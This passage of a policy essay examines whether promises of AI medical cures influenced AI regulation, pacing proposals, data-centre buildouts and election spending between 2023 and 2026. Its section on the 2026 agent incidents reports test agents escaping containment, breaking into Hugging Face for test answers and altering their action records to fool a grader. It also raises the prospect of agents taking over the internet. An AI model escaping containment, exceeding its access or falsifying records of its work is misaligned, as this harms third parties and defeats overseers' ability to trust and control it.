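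Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, came closer to the argument from benefits. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she warned that the bill would not be good for "scientific development". But she was probably thinking at least partly of research on AI itself, because her example was the open publication of the methods behind today's language models. In most of the letter she made other objections, including that the science of AI safety was too young to support the bill's tests and that legislators should worry more about discrimination and deepfakes than about hypothetical catastrophes.

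Lofgren also wrote that companies might decide not to release their models in California, as Meta had recently decided not to release some of its models in Europe. A Californian hospital might then have to do without a model that hospitals in Texas could use, which could affect patients. This would be a loss even if models came out no later elsewhere. Its size would depend on whether companies would give up one of the richest markets in the world to avoid an audit and a safety plan, and Lofgren gave no estimate.

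Lobbyists borrowed arguments from politicians as well as supplying them, so when both use the same argument, it isn't always clear who persuaded whom. Two trade associations, SIIA and CTA (2024), asked the governor for a veto and repeated the concerns of California's members of Congress about start-ups and scientific development. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren's letter in its own.

Supporters of the bill were clearer than its opponents about AI's medical benefits, which they saw as a reason to develop AI carefully. The legislature declared in the bill that AI could bring "advances in medicine, wildfire forecasting and prevention, and climate science". One supporter, whom Senator Wiener's office quoted after the veto, was passionate about AI's potential to save lives through science and medicine but still wanted "legislation with real teeth".

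### The amendments and the veto

Wiener changed the bill substantially in August 2024. Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the organisations that sponsored it, lists the amendments in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The amendments can be matched with earlier objections.

| Objection | Change to the bill |
|---|---|
| Developers could go to prison for a wrong prediction about risk | No penalty of perjury |
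| The state could punish companies before any harm occurred | Civil penalties only for actual harm or an imminent threat |
| A new regulator would add bureaucracy | No Frontier Model Division; an existing agency takes over its main tasks |
| Start-ups that adapt open models would face the full duties | No duties for anyone who spends less than $10 million on adapting a model |
| Developers can't know in advance which tests they will need | Details of tests required before release instead of before training |

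None of these changes exempted medicine or scientific research, though two could have helped researchers. The $10 million threshold would have protected a university that adapted a large model for biology. The amendments also moved CalCompute, a planned public computing centre, to the University of California, where it would support academic research. But the objections that shaped the bill were mostly about cost, liability and open models, and the changes would have helped start-ups in any field as much as drug-discovery laboratories.

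The final bill contained one protection for people who already depended on AI. It required a developer shutting down a model to consider whether this would disrupt critical infrastructure, which the bill defined to include systems vital to public health. This requirement did not address how quickly new models came out.

Anthropic, the developer that did most to improve the bill, was concerned about both excessive rules and catastrophic risk. It at first declined to support the bill and proposed changes. After the legislature adopted many of them, Anthropic (2024) told the governor that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It still worried that auditors might interpret their powers too broadly. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Elon Musk cautiously supported it.

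Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) said the bill might risk "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good". He referred to the public good again near the end, but never mentioned medicine, disease or drugs.

Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was that it singled out models by their size and cost. He wrote that a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. By that standard, an AI tool that helps decide how to treat a patient would deserve more attention than a large model that writes advertisements. Rules based on it would burden medical uses more than SB 1047 did. His reasoning is therefore hard to read as a defence of medical AI, although his veto did spare frontier developers.

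Newsom also agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before regulating AI, and said he had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous 30 days. Companies, start-ups and prominent members of Congress had all asked him to veto SB 1047, so he had many reasons to do so apart from medical benefits. Although the veto is good evidence that a broad coalition could stop a law on frontier models, it provides little evidence that arguments about medical benefits helped.

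### What companies asked of governments

Companies also make their case when governments ask for comments on a policy. In early 2025 the White House invited comments on its AI plans. OpenAI asked for protection from state laws, freedom to train models on copyrighted work, controls on AI exports and more data centres. Google also asked for federal rules to override state ones. Both companies presented these measures largely as ways to keep ahead of other countries, above all China.

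Anthropic's submission said AI might soon match Nobel prizewinners in biology and other fields. The company used this forecast to ask for government tests of dangerous capabilities, tighter controls on chip exports and much more electricity, though the same forecast could have supported an argument about cures. A company can therefore make a strong claim about AI's scientific abilities and use it to argue for closer government oversight.

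The White House's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 predicted that AI would help Americans make new drugs and discover new materials. It recommended automated laboratories and better scientific datasets, which would address some research bottlenecks without faster frontier development. It also proposed steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI laws, because such laws might waste the money and hinder innovation. It did not claim that these laws were delaying particular drugs.

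OpenAI's message to California had changed little by 2025. Its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* called for consistent national rules that would spur innovation, help start-ups and maintain "America's edge over the PRC" (China). The letter said of AI's benefits only that they should reach as many people as possible. By 2026 the company was also lobbying for a larger role for AI in the life sciences, so it may emphasize medical arguments more when officials are deciding about medicine than when they are deciding about frontier models.

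These letters show that the companies often thought they could argue against a law with little or no mention of medicine. The letters are not a reliable measure of what the companies believe, because lobbyists choose arguments that suit the reader, and a state senator trying to prevent catastrophes may be more impressed by legal problems than by talk of cures.

### The ban on state laws and the vote of 99 to 1

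In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. This broad pre-emption would have left a gap, since Congress had no national rules to replace the state ones. Supporters mainly argued that 50 different sets of rules would burden companies and help China catch up.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz tried to save the ban on state AI laws by tying it to federal broadband money. He then agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican, on a five-year version with exceptions for laws that protect children online and laws that protect people's voices and likenesses, which mattered to musicians in Blackburn's state of Tennessee. These changes were meant to satisfy people who feared harm from AI. Medical research needed no exception because the ban would have lifted restrictions on every use of AI.

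Blackburn soon abandoned the compromise because she thought it would still let technology companies exploit children and artists. State governors and attorneys general from both parties had also opposed the ban, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Even Cruz voted for removal once it was clear that he had lost, so the margin overstates opposition to pre-emption. The vote shows that this ban had become impossible to pass, but not that 99 senators wanted states to regulate frontier models or had weighed the effect on medicine.

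### Later pre-emption and the comparison with nuclear power

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and in 2026 his administration proposed a national framework for Congress to enact. The framework would let states keep their powers over zoning, general consumer protection and their own use of AI, but would bar them from restricting how companies develop AI.

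Andrew Ng, who had opposed the pause in 2023, supported the framework and linked it directly to the speed of AI development. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he expresses concern for "the many people that would benefit from faster AI development". He worries that a single bad state law could hold up AI everywhere. This is plausible for laws on development. A company can turn off a feature for users in one state, but it can't easily train a different model for each state, so the strictest law may in practice apply to the whole country. The danger is much smaller if the law requires only a published safety plan.

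Ng compares AI with nuclear power. In his account, oil companies spread exaggerated fears about reactors, which held back nuclear power and led to millions of early deaths from air pollution. He fears that exaggerated worries about AI could have a similar effect. His example gives some support to the argument that delaying a technology can cause harm. Burning coal kills a great many people, and a society that considers only the risks of a new technology can overlook the harm done by the one it would replace.

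But the deaths in Ng's example came from failing to build reactors that engineers already knew how to build. The closest equivalent in AI would be a hospital refusing to use a proven tool for reading scans. Rules on frontier models would be more like rules on an experimental reactor, whose benefits nobody has yet demonstrated. Ng's example is therefore a better argument against rejecting useful AI tools than for developing new models faster.

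The bills in Congress moved away from only lifting rules, since both the June 2026 draft and the FRONTIER Act would have placed national duties on developers. Lori Trahan wanted a version of the act that would leave stricter state laws in force. If Congress passed that version, a developer might face more regulation than before, and supporters of pre-emption who hoped to speed up cures would gain very little.

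### State laws that passed anyway

Newsom signed SB 53, a law on frontier models, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 is a transparency law, without the earlier bill's ban on releasing dangerous models or its yearly audits. The California Legislature opened both bills with almost the same words about advances in medicine, wildfire prevention and climate science. The hope of medical progress therefore can't explain why Newsom signed one and rejected the other, and SB 53's lighter duties are a much better explanation.

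New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes. Under the version the legislature passed, accredited colleges and universities did not count as large developers when they were doing academic research. This exemption would have spared almost no one, even though it looks like a success for the argument from benefits by the third test. The bill applied only to models that cost enormous sums to train, and few if any universities could afford one. A company building a frontier model to cure cancer would still have had to comply.

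The changes that Hochul negotiated mattered more. They greatly reduced the law's fines and brought it close to SB 53, which at least partly addressed the industry's complaint about differing state rules. Illinois has since passed a similar law, SB 315. Three large states have now regulated frontier developers while companies were making ever greater claims about AI and medicine.

The argument may still have had some effect. Legislators might have passed stricter laws if they had expected less from AI, but nobody can observe what they would have done. Fears for start-ups and complaints about inconsistent rules would also explain the same compromises. These laws are so mild that a supporter of rapid medical progress would have little reason to fight them. A law that could delay models by a year would be a much better test of the argument's influence.

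### Medical devices and the EU's Digital Omnibus

Medical arguments were most specific in Europe, where they concerned hospital devices rather than frontier models. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies many medical devices that contain AI as high-risk. Their makers must meet requirements on data, documentation and human oversight, and many already need independent certification for their products under the EU's law on medical devices.

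MedTech Europe, which represents device makers, argued that overlapping rules would add costs and could delay patients' access to new devices. It wanted the EU to regulate AI in devices mainly through existing medical law. This argument is much more precise than the promise that AI will cure cancer, because the group identified the products, the rules that would delay them and a change that would solve the problem while keeping some protection for patients. There are also reasons to doubt it. The medical law was not written with AI in mind, and a device that works badly for some groups of patients can do harm.

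In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify several digital laws. The part on AI became law in July 2026. It delayed the duties for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. It also delayed the duties for other high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to choose job applicants, by 16 months, to December 2027.

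The delay gave medical device makers an extra year, but it also covered makers of toys and lifts, so concern for patients can't be the main reason for it. The Commission's main explanation was that the technical standards companies need to comply were not ready. It also wanted to reduce costs for European businesses and make them more competitive. The medical lobby's influence is clearer in a separate proposal from December 2025, in which the Commission adopted the idea of regulating AI in medical devices chiefly through medical law.

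Even if the device makers had got everything they wanted, frontier development would not have sped up. Most of their products are specialised systems, and the Omnibus did not postpone the duties that the AI Act had imposed on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. From the start, the Act had also exempted AI built solely for scientific research. European legislators could therefore accommodate medicine and science without loosening the rules on the most capable models.

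## Benefits as a case against pauses and for more computing power

Nobody can name the products that slowing frontier development as a whole would delay, as European device makers could when they faced a rule, because the models in question don't exist yet. In 2023 the request for a halt came mostly from outside the leading companies, which continued development. In 2026 the heads of several of those companies supported a slowdown, while the White House, smaller companies and some commentators opposed it.

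### The six-month pause of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute (2023) published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months and use the time to develop shared safety procedures. The institute called for governments to impose a moratorium if companies refused to stop. It also proposed new regulators, tracking of large amounts of computing power, and legal liability for harm. The signatories included Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

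The institute didn't think people would have to give up much. It wrote that society could enjoy an "AI summer", in which people made good use of the systems they had and adapted to them. A hospital could have kept building tools with GPT-4 throughout a six-month pause. The letter contained no estimate of what patients might lose if a better model came later.

Andrew Ng thought a pause would hold back the new applications he was seeing in health care and education, which a better GPT-4 would help. He also argued that only governments could enforce a pause, and that letting them halt a technology they didn't understand would set a terrible precedent. Bill Gates told Reuters that AI had huge benefits and that asking one group to pause wouldn't solve its problems. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, discussed the letter publicly with Ng that April. He accepted regulation of products but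 objected to any limit on research. His objection is about scientific freedom and would apply equally to research with no medical use.

The pause would probably not have delayed better models by a full six months. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Competitors still behind GPT-4 could have kept training until they caught up. The loss might therefore have been smaller than Ng feared, at least if the pause had ended on time.

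Amodei has a different reason for thinking that a pause in 2023 "made little sense". He argues that researchers could have done little with the extra time, because the models of the day were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack. He compares studying their risks to learning human psychology from bacteria. This objection no longer applies once models are capable enough to study, whereas Ng could have opposed a pause even if it had made AI safer, provided that the lost applications mattered more.

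### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported that two test models escaped the closed environment meant to contain them, reached the open internet and broke into another company's systems. That company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, the agents believed they would find some of the test answers there, and afterwards altered records of their actions to fool the automated grader.

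Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. Less serious incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. Amodei acknowledges that the Hugging Face attack did minimal economic damage and hurt nobody, but he worries about a group of agents that behaves just as badly and is more capable. He thinks such a group might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers within six to twelve months.

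The incidents happened while AI was taking over more of the work of building new AI. If each model helps build a better one, progress could become too fast for people to check. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and it was the other main reason people who had not supported a pause in 2023 wanted to slow down in 2026.

### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared in late July and has since grown to 1,386 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The employees who signed it asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI research. They argued that no company or country wants to slow down while its competitors carry on.

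The letter presented time as something society might need to "realize AI's potential", and didn't ask anybody to give up a benefit yet. Jasjeet Sekhon, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, made the same connection in a comment on the letter. He expects AI to cure diseases, and thinks people can have such benefits while managing the risks only if they build the tools for pacing before they need them.

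OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter. Altman said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare. Gold reports that Meta declined to comment, although the chief scientist of its AI division had signed.

In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, examine the employees' case without assuming it is right. They identify three claims behind it: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that an ability to slow down would be a good response. They name new cures as one reason not to slow AI lightly, but they want the government to prepare for pacing by choosing measures that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated. This is a sensible way to treat uncertain benefits, because preparing for a slowdown does patients almost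 no harm unless the slowdown happens.

### Amodei's two essays

Amodei's September essay went further, since he wanted companies to start slowing down. He proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators:** outside experts would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- **Coordination among democracies:** companies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* explains that this would need a waiver from antitrust law, which normally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products.
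- **Global coordination:** the United States and its allies would seek agreements with China, on a scale that runs from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, Amodei wants companies to use the time gained by slowing down to run their operations more carefully, test models more thoroughly, study what happens inside them, and work on alignment, the problem of making a model's aims match what people intend.

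Amodei never estimates how many people might die because of the extra year or two he proposes. In the basic example used earlier to count deaths from delay, one or two years would mean 6 to 12 million deaths if patients waited the whole time. To make up for them, pacing would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.08 to 0.15 percentage points. The large reduction he expects would easily exceed that for anyone who thinks the risk is more than a fraction of a percent. Someone who thinks it is smaller could accept everything he says about medicine and reasonably reject his proposal.

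Amodei kept making the medical promise after he called for a slowdown. Reece (2026), in *Disease relics*, quotes a November clip in which Amodei predicts that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. If pacing adds a year or two, some of those cures should arrive later, so it matters whether his forecast already includes the delay. Amodei also gives a commercial reason for caution, which is that society will let a company build the benefits if it trusts the company to get the risks right. Reece considers this the best justification he has seen for Anthropic's approach, but he fears that too much gloom will stop people from trusting any AI company.

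Amodei began the sequel, published on 30 November, with his training as a biologist and his hope of finding treatments for diseases that had affected his family. He then set out principles for a law that would require companies to assess a new model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before selling it. He again proposed outside testing and a government power to block a model. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* adds that a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would prevent a model from building its own successor without human involvement.

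Anthropic also announced that it had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 employees from improving capabilities to safety work. For 14 days after training a new model, it will not use that model for research on the capabilities of the next one. As La Nación describes it, this rule restricts only AI research, so it need not delay any medical use, though a biologist would lose time later if the rule delayed the next model's release.

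A delay at one company probably harms patients very little, because hospitals and laboratories can use a competitor's model. It may also do little for the world's safety, since the competitor can keep developing AI. A slowdown that covers every company harms patients more and improves safety more. Opponents of a slowdown therefore can't fairly weigh the medical harm of a universal slowdown against the small safety gain from one company's voluntary delay.

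| Proposal | What it asked for | How its authors treated the benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Six months without training models stronger than GPT-4 | People could go on using existing models |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Tools for slowing automated AI research | Having time might help people to gain the benefits |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Slower improvement of models, starting now | Progress would still seem fast |
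| Amodei, November 2026 | A law with tests, waiting periods and a power to block models | The benefits are one reason to slow down without stopping |

### Who opposed pacing, and why

President Trump was the most powerful opponent, and his reported objections were about China and business. NPR quotes him as writing that China was "the only one that is happy" about fears of AI. The New Indian Express reports that he called the fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said nothing else would matter if China took the lead, and neither man mentioned patients or cures in these remarks.

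China showed little sign of being happy with Amodei's plan. Alberto reports that the Global Times, a state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei did want to keep advanced chips from China while American companies slowed down, so Chinese officials had some reason to see the plan as hostile.

Smaller AI companies feared that a pause would weaken their position. David Bellamy works at the Institute of Foundation Models, a developer backed by the United Arab Emirates, and estimates that its model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He told NPR that whoever had the strongest model at the start of a freeze would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, said that a privately coordinated slowdown would "lock in the advantage" of companies with the most computing power and money.

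Whether they are right depends on which training the rule stops. If everyone has to stop training, Bellamy's institute stays six months behind for as long as the freeze lasts. If the rule applies only to models stronger than today's best, as the 2023 letter proposed, the institute can use the freeze to catch up. A slowdown agreed between companies is easier to abuse than a public law, so Frosst's objection is weaker against the legislation Amodei outlined in November.

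Others used antitrust law. Four people who pay for AI products sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. The benefit they claimed to be losing was faster improvement of their paid subscriptions. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", but offered their own plan for talks on AI safety.

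Outlets as different as Time and The American Conservative ran essays against pacing. Time published Kumar's *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (2026). The American Conservative essay argued that regulation would create a cartel, because only large companies could afford to comply. It also pointed to financial and family ties between Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. These ties are a good reason to let somebody other than Anthropic choose the evaluators, but they are irrelevant to how many people would die if slower AI development delayed a drug.

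| Who objected | Main objection | Use of medical benefits |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump | China would gain | None in the remarks quoted here |
| Perplexity, Cohere and the Institute of Foundation Models | The leading companies would keep their advantage | None in their comments to NPR |
| Four consumers, in a lawsuit | Competitors made an illegal agreement | None; they cite slower improvement of subscriptions |
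| The American Conservative | Regulation would create a cartel | Little; its case concerns competition |
| Townhall | A slowdown could harm patients | Central |

The medical case was prominent in at least one article against pacing, but the best-known opponents mostly relied on other arguments. Among investors, Marc Andreessen had made the medical case most forcefully three years earlier. In 2026 Amodei and Sekhon both talked about cures while asking for the means to slow down, and one of them opened his essay with his own cancer, which made it hard to accuse him of ignoring the disease. This may explain why opponents used the argument so little.

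### China and the cost to patients

The argument that an American slowdown would give China the lead conflicts with the argument that it would delay cures for patients. If Chinese laboratories continued at full speed while American companies slowed down, Chinese models could help discover drugs, and patients everywhere might eventually benefit. Anyone who expects China to race ahead should therefore expect an American slowdown to delay cures by less than its full length. Patients would wait the full length only if China slowed down too, and then the United States would have no reason to fear losing its lead.

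China might also slow down without meaning to. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. They can train on the outputs of American models, for instance, or copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. If the estimate is roughly right, following closely shortens their lag by about seven months, and they would have less to follow if American companies slowed down.

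The article considers two kinds of slowdown. Limits on computing power, or on using AI in AI research, would cost the United States part of its lead but probably not all of it. If companies kept building at full speed but held finished models back for longer tests, the true gap might stay the same or grow, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from. Patients would wait longer under either policy, though a company testing a model could give selected medical researchers early access, as Anthropic did with defenders in Project Glasswing.

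This makes a moderate slowdown by one country more plausible than Trump suggests, but it doesn't make a long one much more plausible. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks that many years of slowdown are needed to make the risk very small. The American lead is far shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

### The dispute in December 2026

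Critics answered Amodei's sequel within days, and some thought he was asking for too little. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a research group, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. He would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. He quotes Amodei's sentence about AI's "great benefits" but rejects his conclusion. Lifland could agree that the benefits are great, because his case depends on how long it takes to make superintelligent AI safe.

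Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports several of Amodei's proposals, including his view that states should be free to go further than a federal law. But he is frustrated that Amodei feels obliged to begin his essays with AI's great potential. He complains that Amodei asserts that everything will turn out well if people do their jobs, without really arguing for it. A forecast of cures describes what people could gain if the technology is safe, without estimating how likely that is.

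Opponents doubted Amodei's motives. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) noted that Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and argued that regulation would put the company's allies in charge of its competitors. The same suspicion should apply to his medical forecasts, because a company that sells AI also gains from predicting cures.

Some supporters of a slowdown think it would do less harm than either side assumes, because people haven't made full use of the models they have. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) cites a survey in which 88 percent of organisations used AI in at least one part of their business in 2025. Yet the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that workers used generative AI for only 5.7 percent of working hours in August 2025. Companies still have to connect AI to their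 data and redesign how people work. Many hospitals probably have to do the same, but a laboratory that has already tried the best available model on its problem and failed has less to gain from fuller use of existing models.

### The cancer claims at the Stargate announcement

Opponents of a slowdown cite future cures to defend the speed of AI development, and companies have also cited them to justify its scale. On 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration, Trump hosted the White House launch of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, the software company Oracle, the Japanese investor SoftBank and others to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres over four years.

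Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, described a personalised cancer vaccine at the event. AI would find signs of a dangerous cancer in a blood test, and doctors would sequence the tumour's genes. AI would then help design a vaccine for that patient, and robots could make it in about 48 hours. Altman predicted that AI would cure diseases "at an unprecedented rate", including various cancers and heart disease. In their written announcement, the companies emphasised jobs, national security and American leadership in AI.

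Research on personalised cancer vaccines like the one Ellison described began before Stargate. Moderna and Merck tested theirs in a trial of 157 people with melanoma, a skin cancer. Patients who received the vaccine with an existing drug were 44 percent less likely to relapse or die than those who received the drug alone. The companies began a Phase III trial in 2023. They use specialised software to choose up to 34 mutations in each patient's tumour for the vaccine to target, which takes a tiny fraction of the computing power that Stargate would provide. Making a vaccine in two days instead of several weeks would help a patient whose cancer is spreading, but it would not make the trials much shorter.

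### Altman's ten gigawatts

In a September 2025 blog post, *Abundant Intelligence*, Altman wrote, "Maybe with 10 gigawatts of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer." He said the same amount might instead provide a tutor for every student on earth, and that companies should build enough for both because nobody wanted to choose between them. The day before the post, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia had announced plans for data centres that would use at least ten gigawatts of electricity, about as much as ten large nuclear reactors produce.

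Altman said only "maybe", and he offered no calculation that leads from ten gigawatts to a cure. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said ten gigawatts would power four to five million chips. If four million of them each carried out 10^15 operations a second in practice, together they would perform 4 × 10^21 a second. Evo 2, one of the largest specialised models in biology, took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations to train, so the whole system could in principle repeat that training in about nine minutes. Specialised models of today's size therefore don't need ten gigawatts. Almost all of the power would go to training general models and running many copies of them.

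There is good evidence that more computing power makes general models better at what they learn in training. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), researchers at OpenAI measured a model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next piece of text, and found that it falls in a regular way:

loss ∝ (computing power used in training)^(−0.05)

Ten times the computing power therefore lowers the loss by about 11 percent. Small reductions in the loss have often come with large gains in what a model can do, so the formula is a reasonable basis for expecting better general models. But it describes how well a model predicts text, and no similar formula relates computing power to the number of diseases cured.

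Computing power also lets a company run more copies of a model at once. The search of viral enzymes, for example, used some 950 Claude agents over 21 hours, and ten gigawatts would allow a great many such searches. This is the most plausible link between Altman's figure and medicine, although people still have to test the candidates each search produces.

The effect of those tests is easy to calculate. By the estimates of Paul and colleagues, it takes 4.5 years to find a good molecule for a chosen target and another nine to test and approve it. Suppose, generously, that doubling the computing power halves the search. Then:

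total time = 9 + 4.5 ÷ (increase in computing power) years

| Computing power | Years to an approved drug | Saved by the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 13.5 | – |
| Twice as much | 11.3 | 27 months |
| Four times as much | 10.1 | 14 months |
| Eight times as much | 9.6 | 7 months |
| Unlimited | 9.0 | – |

Each doubling costs more than the last and saves half as much time. Altman could reply that the table leaves out the most important effect, which is that a much better model might also prevent many Phase II failures. But more chips can't supply data from patients and experiments, which may be what biologists mainly lack.

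Cancer is hundreds of diseases with different causes, so a model could help cure one type of leukaemia and contribute nothing against pancreatic cancer. A claim about a specific cancer, with a date and a measure of survival, would be much easier to test than a claim about cancer in general.

Even if ten gigawatts were enough to find a cure, a company would not have to use them for that. A week after Altman's post, OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing AI videos. When a critic contrasted it with the promise to cure cancer, Altman replied that OpenAI needed the money mostly for AI that can do science, and that enjoyable products could help pay for the computing. This is a fair answer, since companies often fund research from sales. But it also means that a government that approves a data centre because of cancer research may get one used mainly for something else.

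Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* suggests other reasons for building on this scale. Many developers believe that the first company with a fully self-improving model will pull permanently ahead, and they fear both China and one another. Their enormous investment also puts them under pressure to earn revenue quickly. Hospitals might eventually gain from cheaper computing, but none of these motives would lead a company to put work on cancer ahead of better-paying customers.

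### Local disputes over data centres

Arguments about cures have been much less prominent in local decisions about whether to allow data centres. In Saline Township, Michigan, the board voted in September 2025 against rezoning farmland for a site that later became part of Stargate. The developer sued, and the township let the project go ahead under a settlement that included money for local fire departments and for preserving farmland. In Tucson, Arizona, supporters of a large project promised jobs and tax revenue, while residents worried about water and electricity. The city council voted unanimously against the project in August 2025.

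In Memphis, Tennessee, opponents of the Colossus data centre made health a central issue. Musk's company xAI powered the site with gas turbines near neighbourhoods where many people already had asthma, and residents and civil rights groups objected to the pollution. Three disputes are too few to rule out that some developer has promised a town medical cures, but they suggest that developers usually offer jobs, taxes and payments to the community.

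A promise of cures would be a weak argument for a data centre at a town meeting, even if it were true. The town would bear all the noise and some of the cost of new power lines, while the medical benefits would go to the whole world. If the council says no, the developer will usually build somewhere else, and patients will lose a few months at most. But if every council reasons this way, there may be too little computing power for useful work, including on existing models and specialised systems. The medical benefits are therefore a better argument against a national limit on data centres than against one town's refusal.

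## Campaign money and advertising

Data-centre developers offered towns jobs and payments rather than cures, and the AI industry made a similar choice with voters in the 2026 elections. Most of its campaign money went through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. One network of these groups wants light regulation and a federal law to override state AI laws, while its main rival wants stronger safeguards. Super PACs report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but both networks also include nonprofits that can keep their donors secret.

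### Leading the Future

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million. Its founders followed the example of Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to help friendly candidates of both parties and attack its critics. According to the founding press release, quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*, the group would oppose policies that stifle innovation, help China take the lead in AI, or "make it harder to bring AI's benefits into the world". The last of these objections is the argument from benefits, made here to journalists and politicians.

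The network's main donors are OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) puts their gifts at $125 million, based on FEC filings. Marc Andreessen himself gave $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

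| Period | Leading the Future's own account |
|---|---|
| August to December 2025 | Raised more than $50 million |
| January to March 2026 | Raised $25 million, all from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders; passed $13 million to affiliates; had about $51 million left |
| April to June 2026 | Passed $20 million to affiliates; had $31.5 million left |
| By early November 2026 | Had paid out about $52 million in all |
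| After the election | Had just over $20 million left |

The 2026 quarterly figures come from two Axios reports on the filings, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* and *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. They are hard to reconcile with the $125 million total, since a committee that had received that much and paid out $52 million would have $73 million left. Some of the $125 million may have gone directly to affiliated groups, or may have been pledges.

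Two affiliates of Leading the Future buy the advertisements, Think Big in Democratic races and American Mission in Republican ones. Leading the Future had given each $20 million by November. It is hard to find out who makes the advertisements. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026), the Campaign Legal Center, an ethics group, alleges that both committees sent more than 90 percent of their spending to two Delaware companies registered on the same day.

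Build American AI, a nonprofit offshoot of Leading the Future, runs ads about policy rather than candidates. It planned to spend at least $10 million by spring 2026, mainly to promote federal rules over state ones, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*. Leading the Future's leaders said they would highlight what AI offers "workers and communities".

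### Public First and Guardrails Alliance

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First in late 2025 to support candidates who want to regulate AI. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, finances three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans, and the bipartisan Public First PAC. By November, Public First Action had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC and $7.9 million to Defending Our Values PAC.

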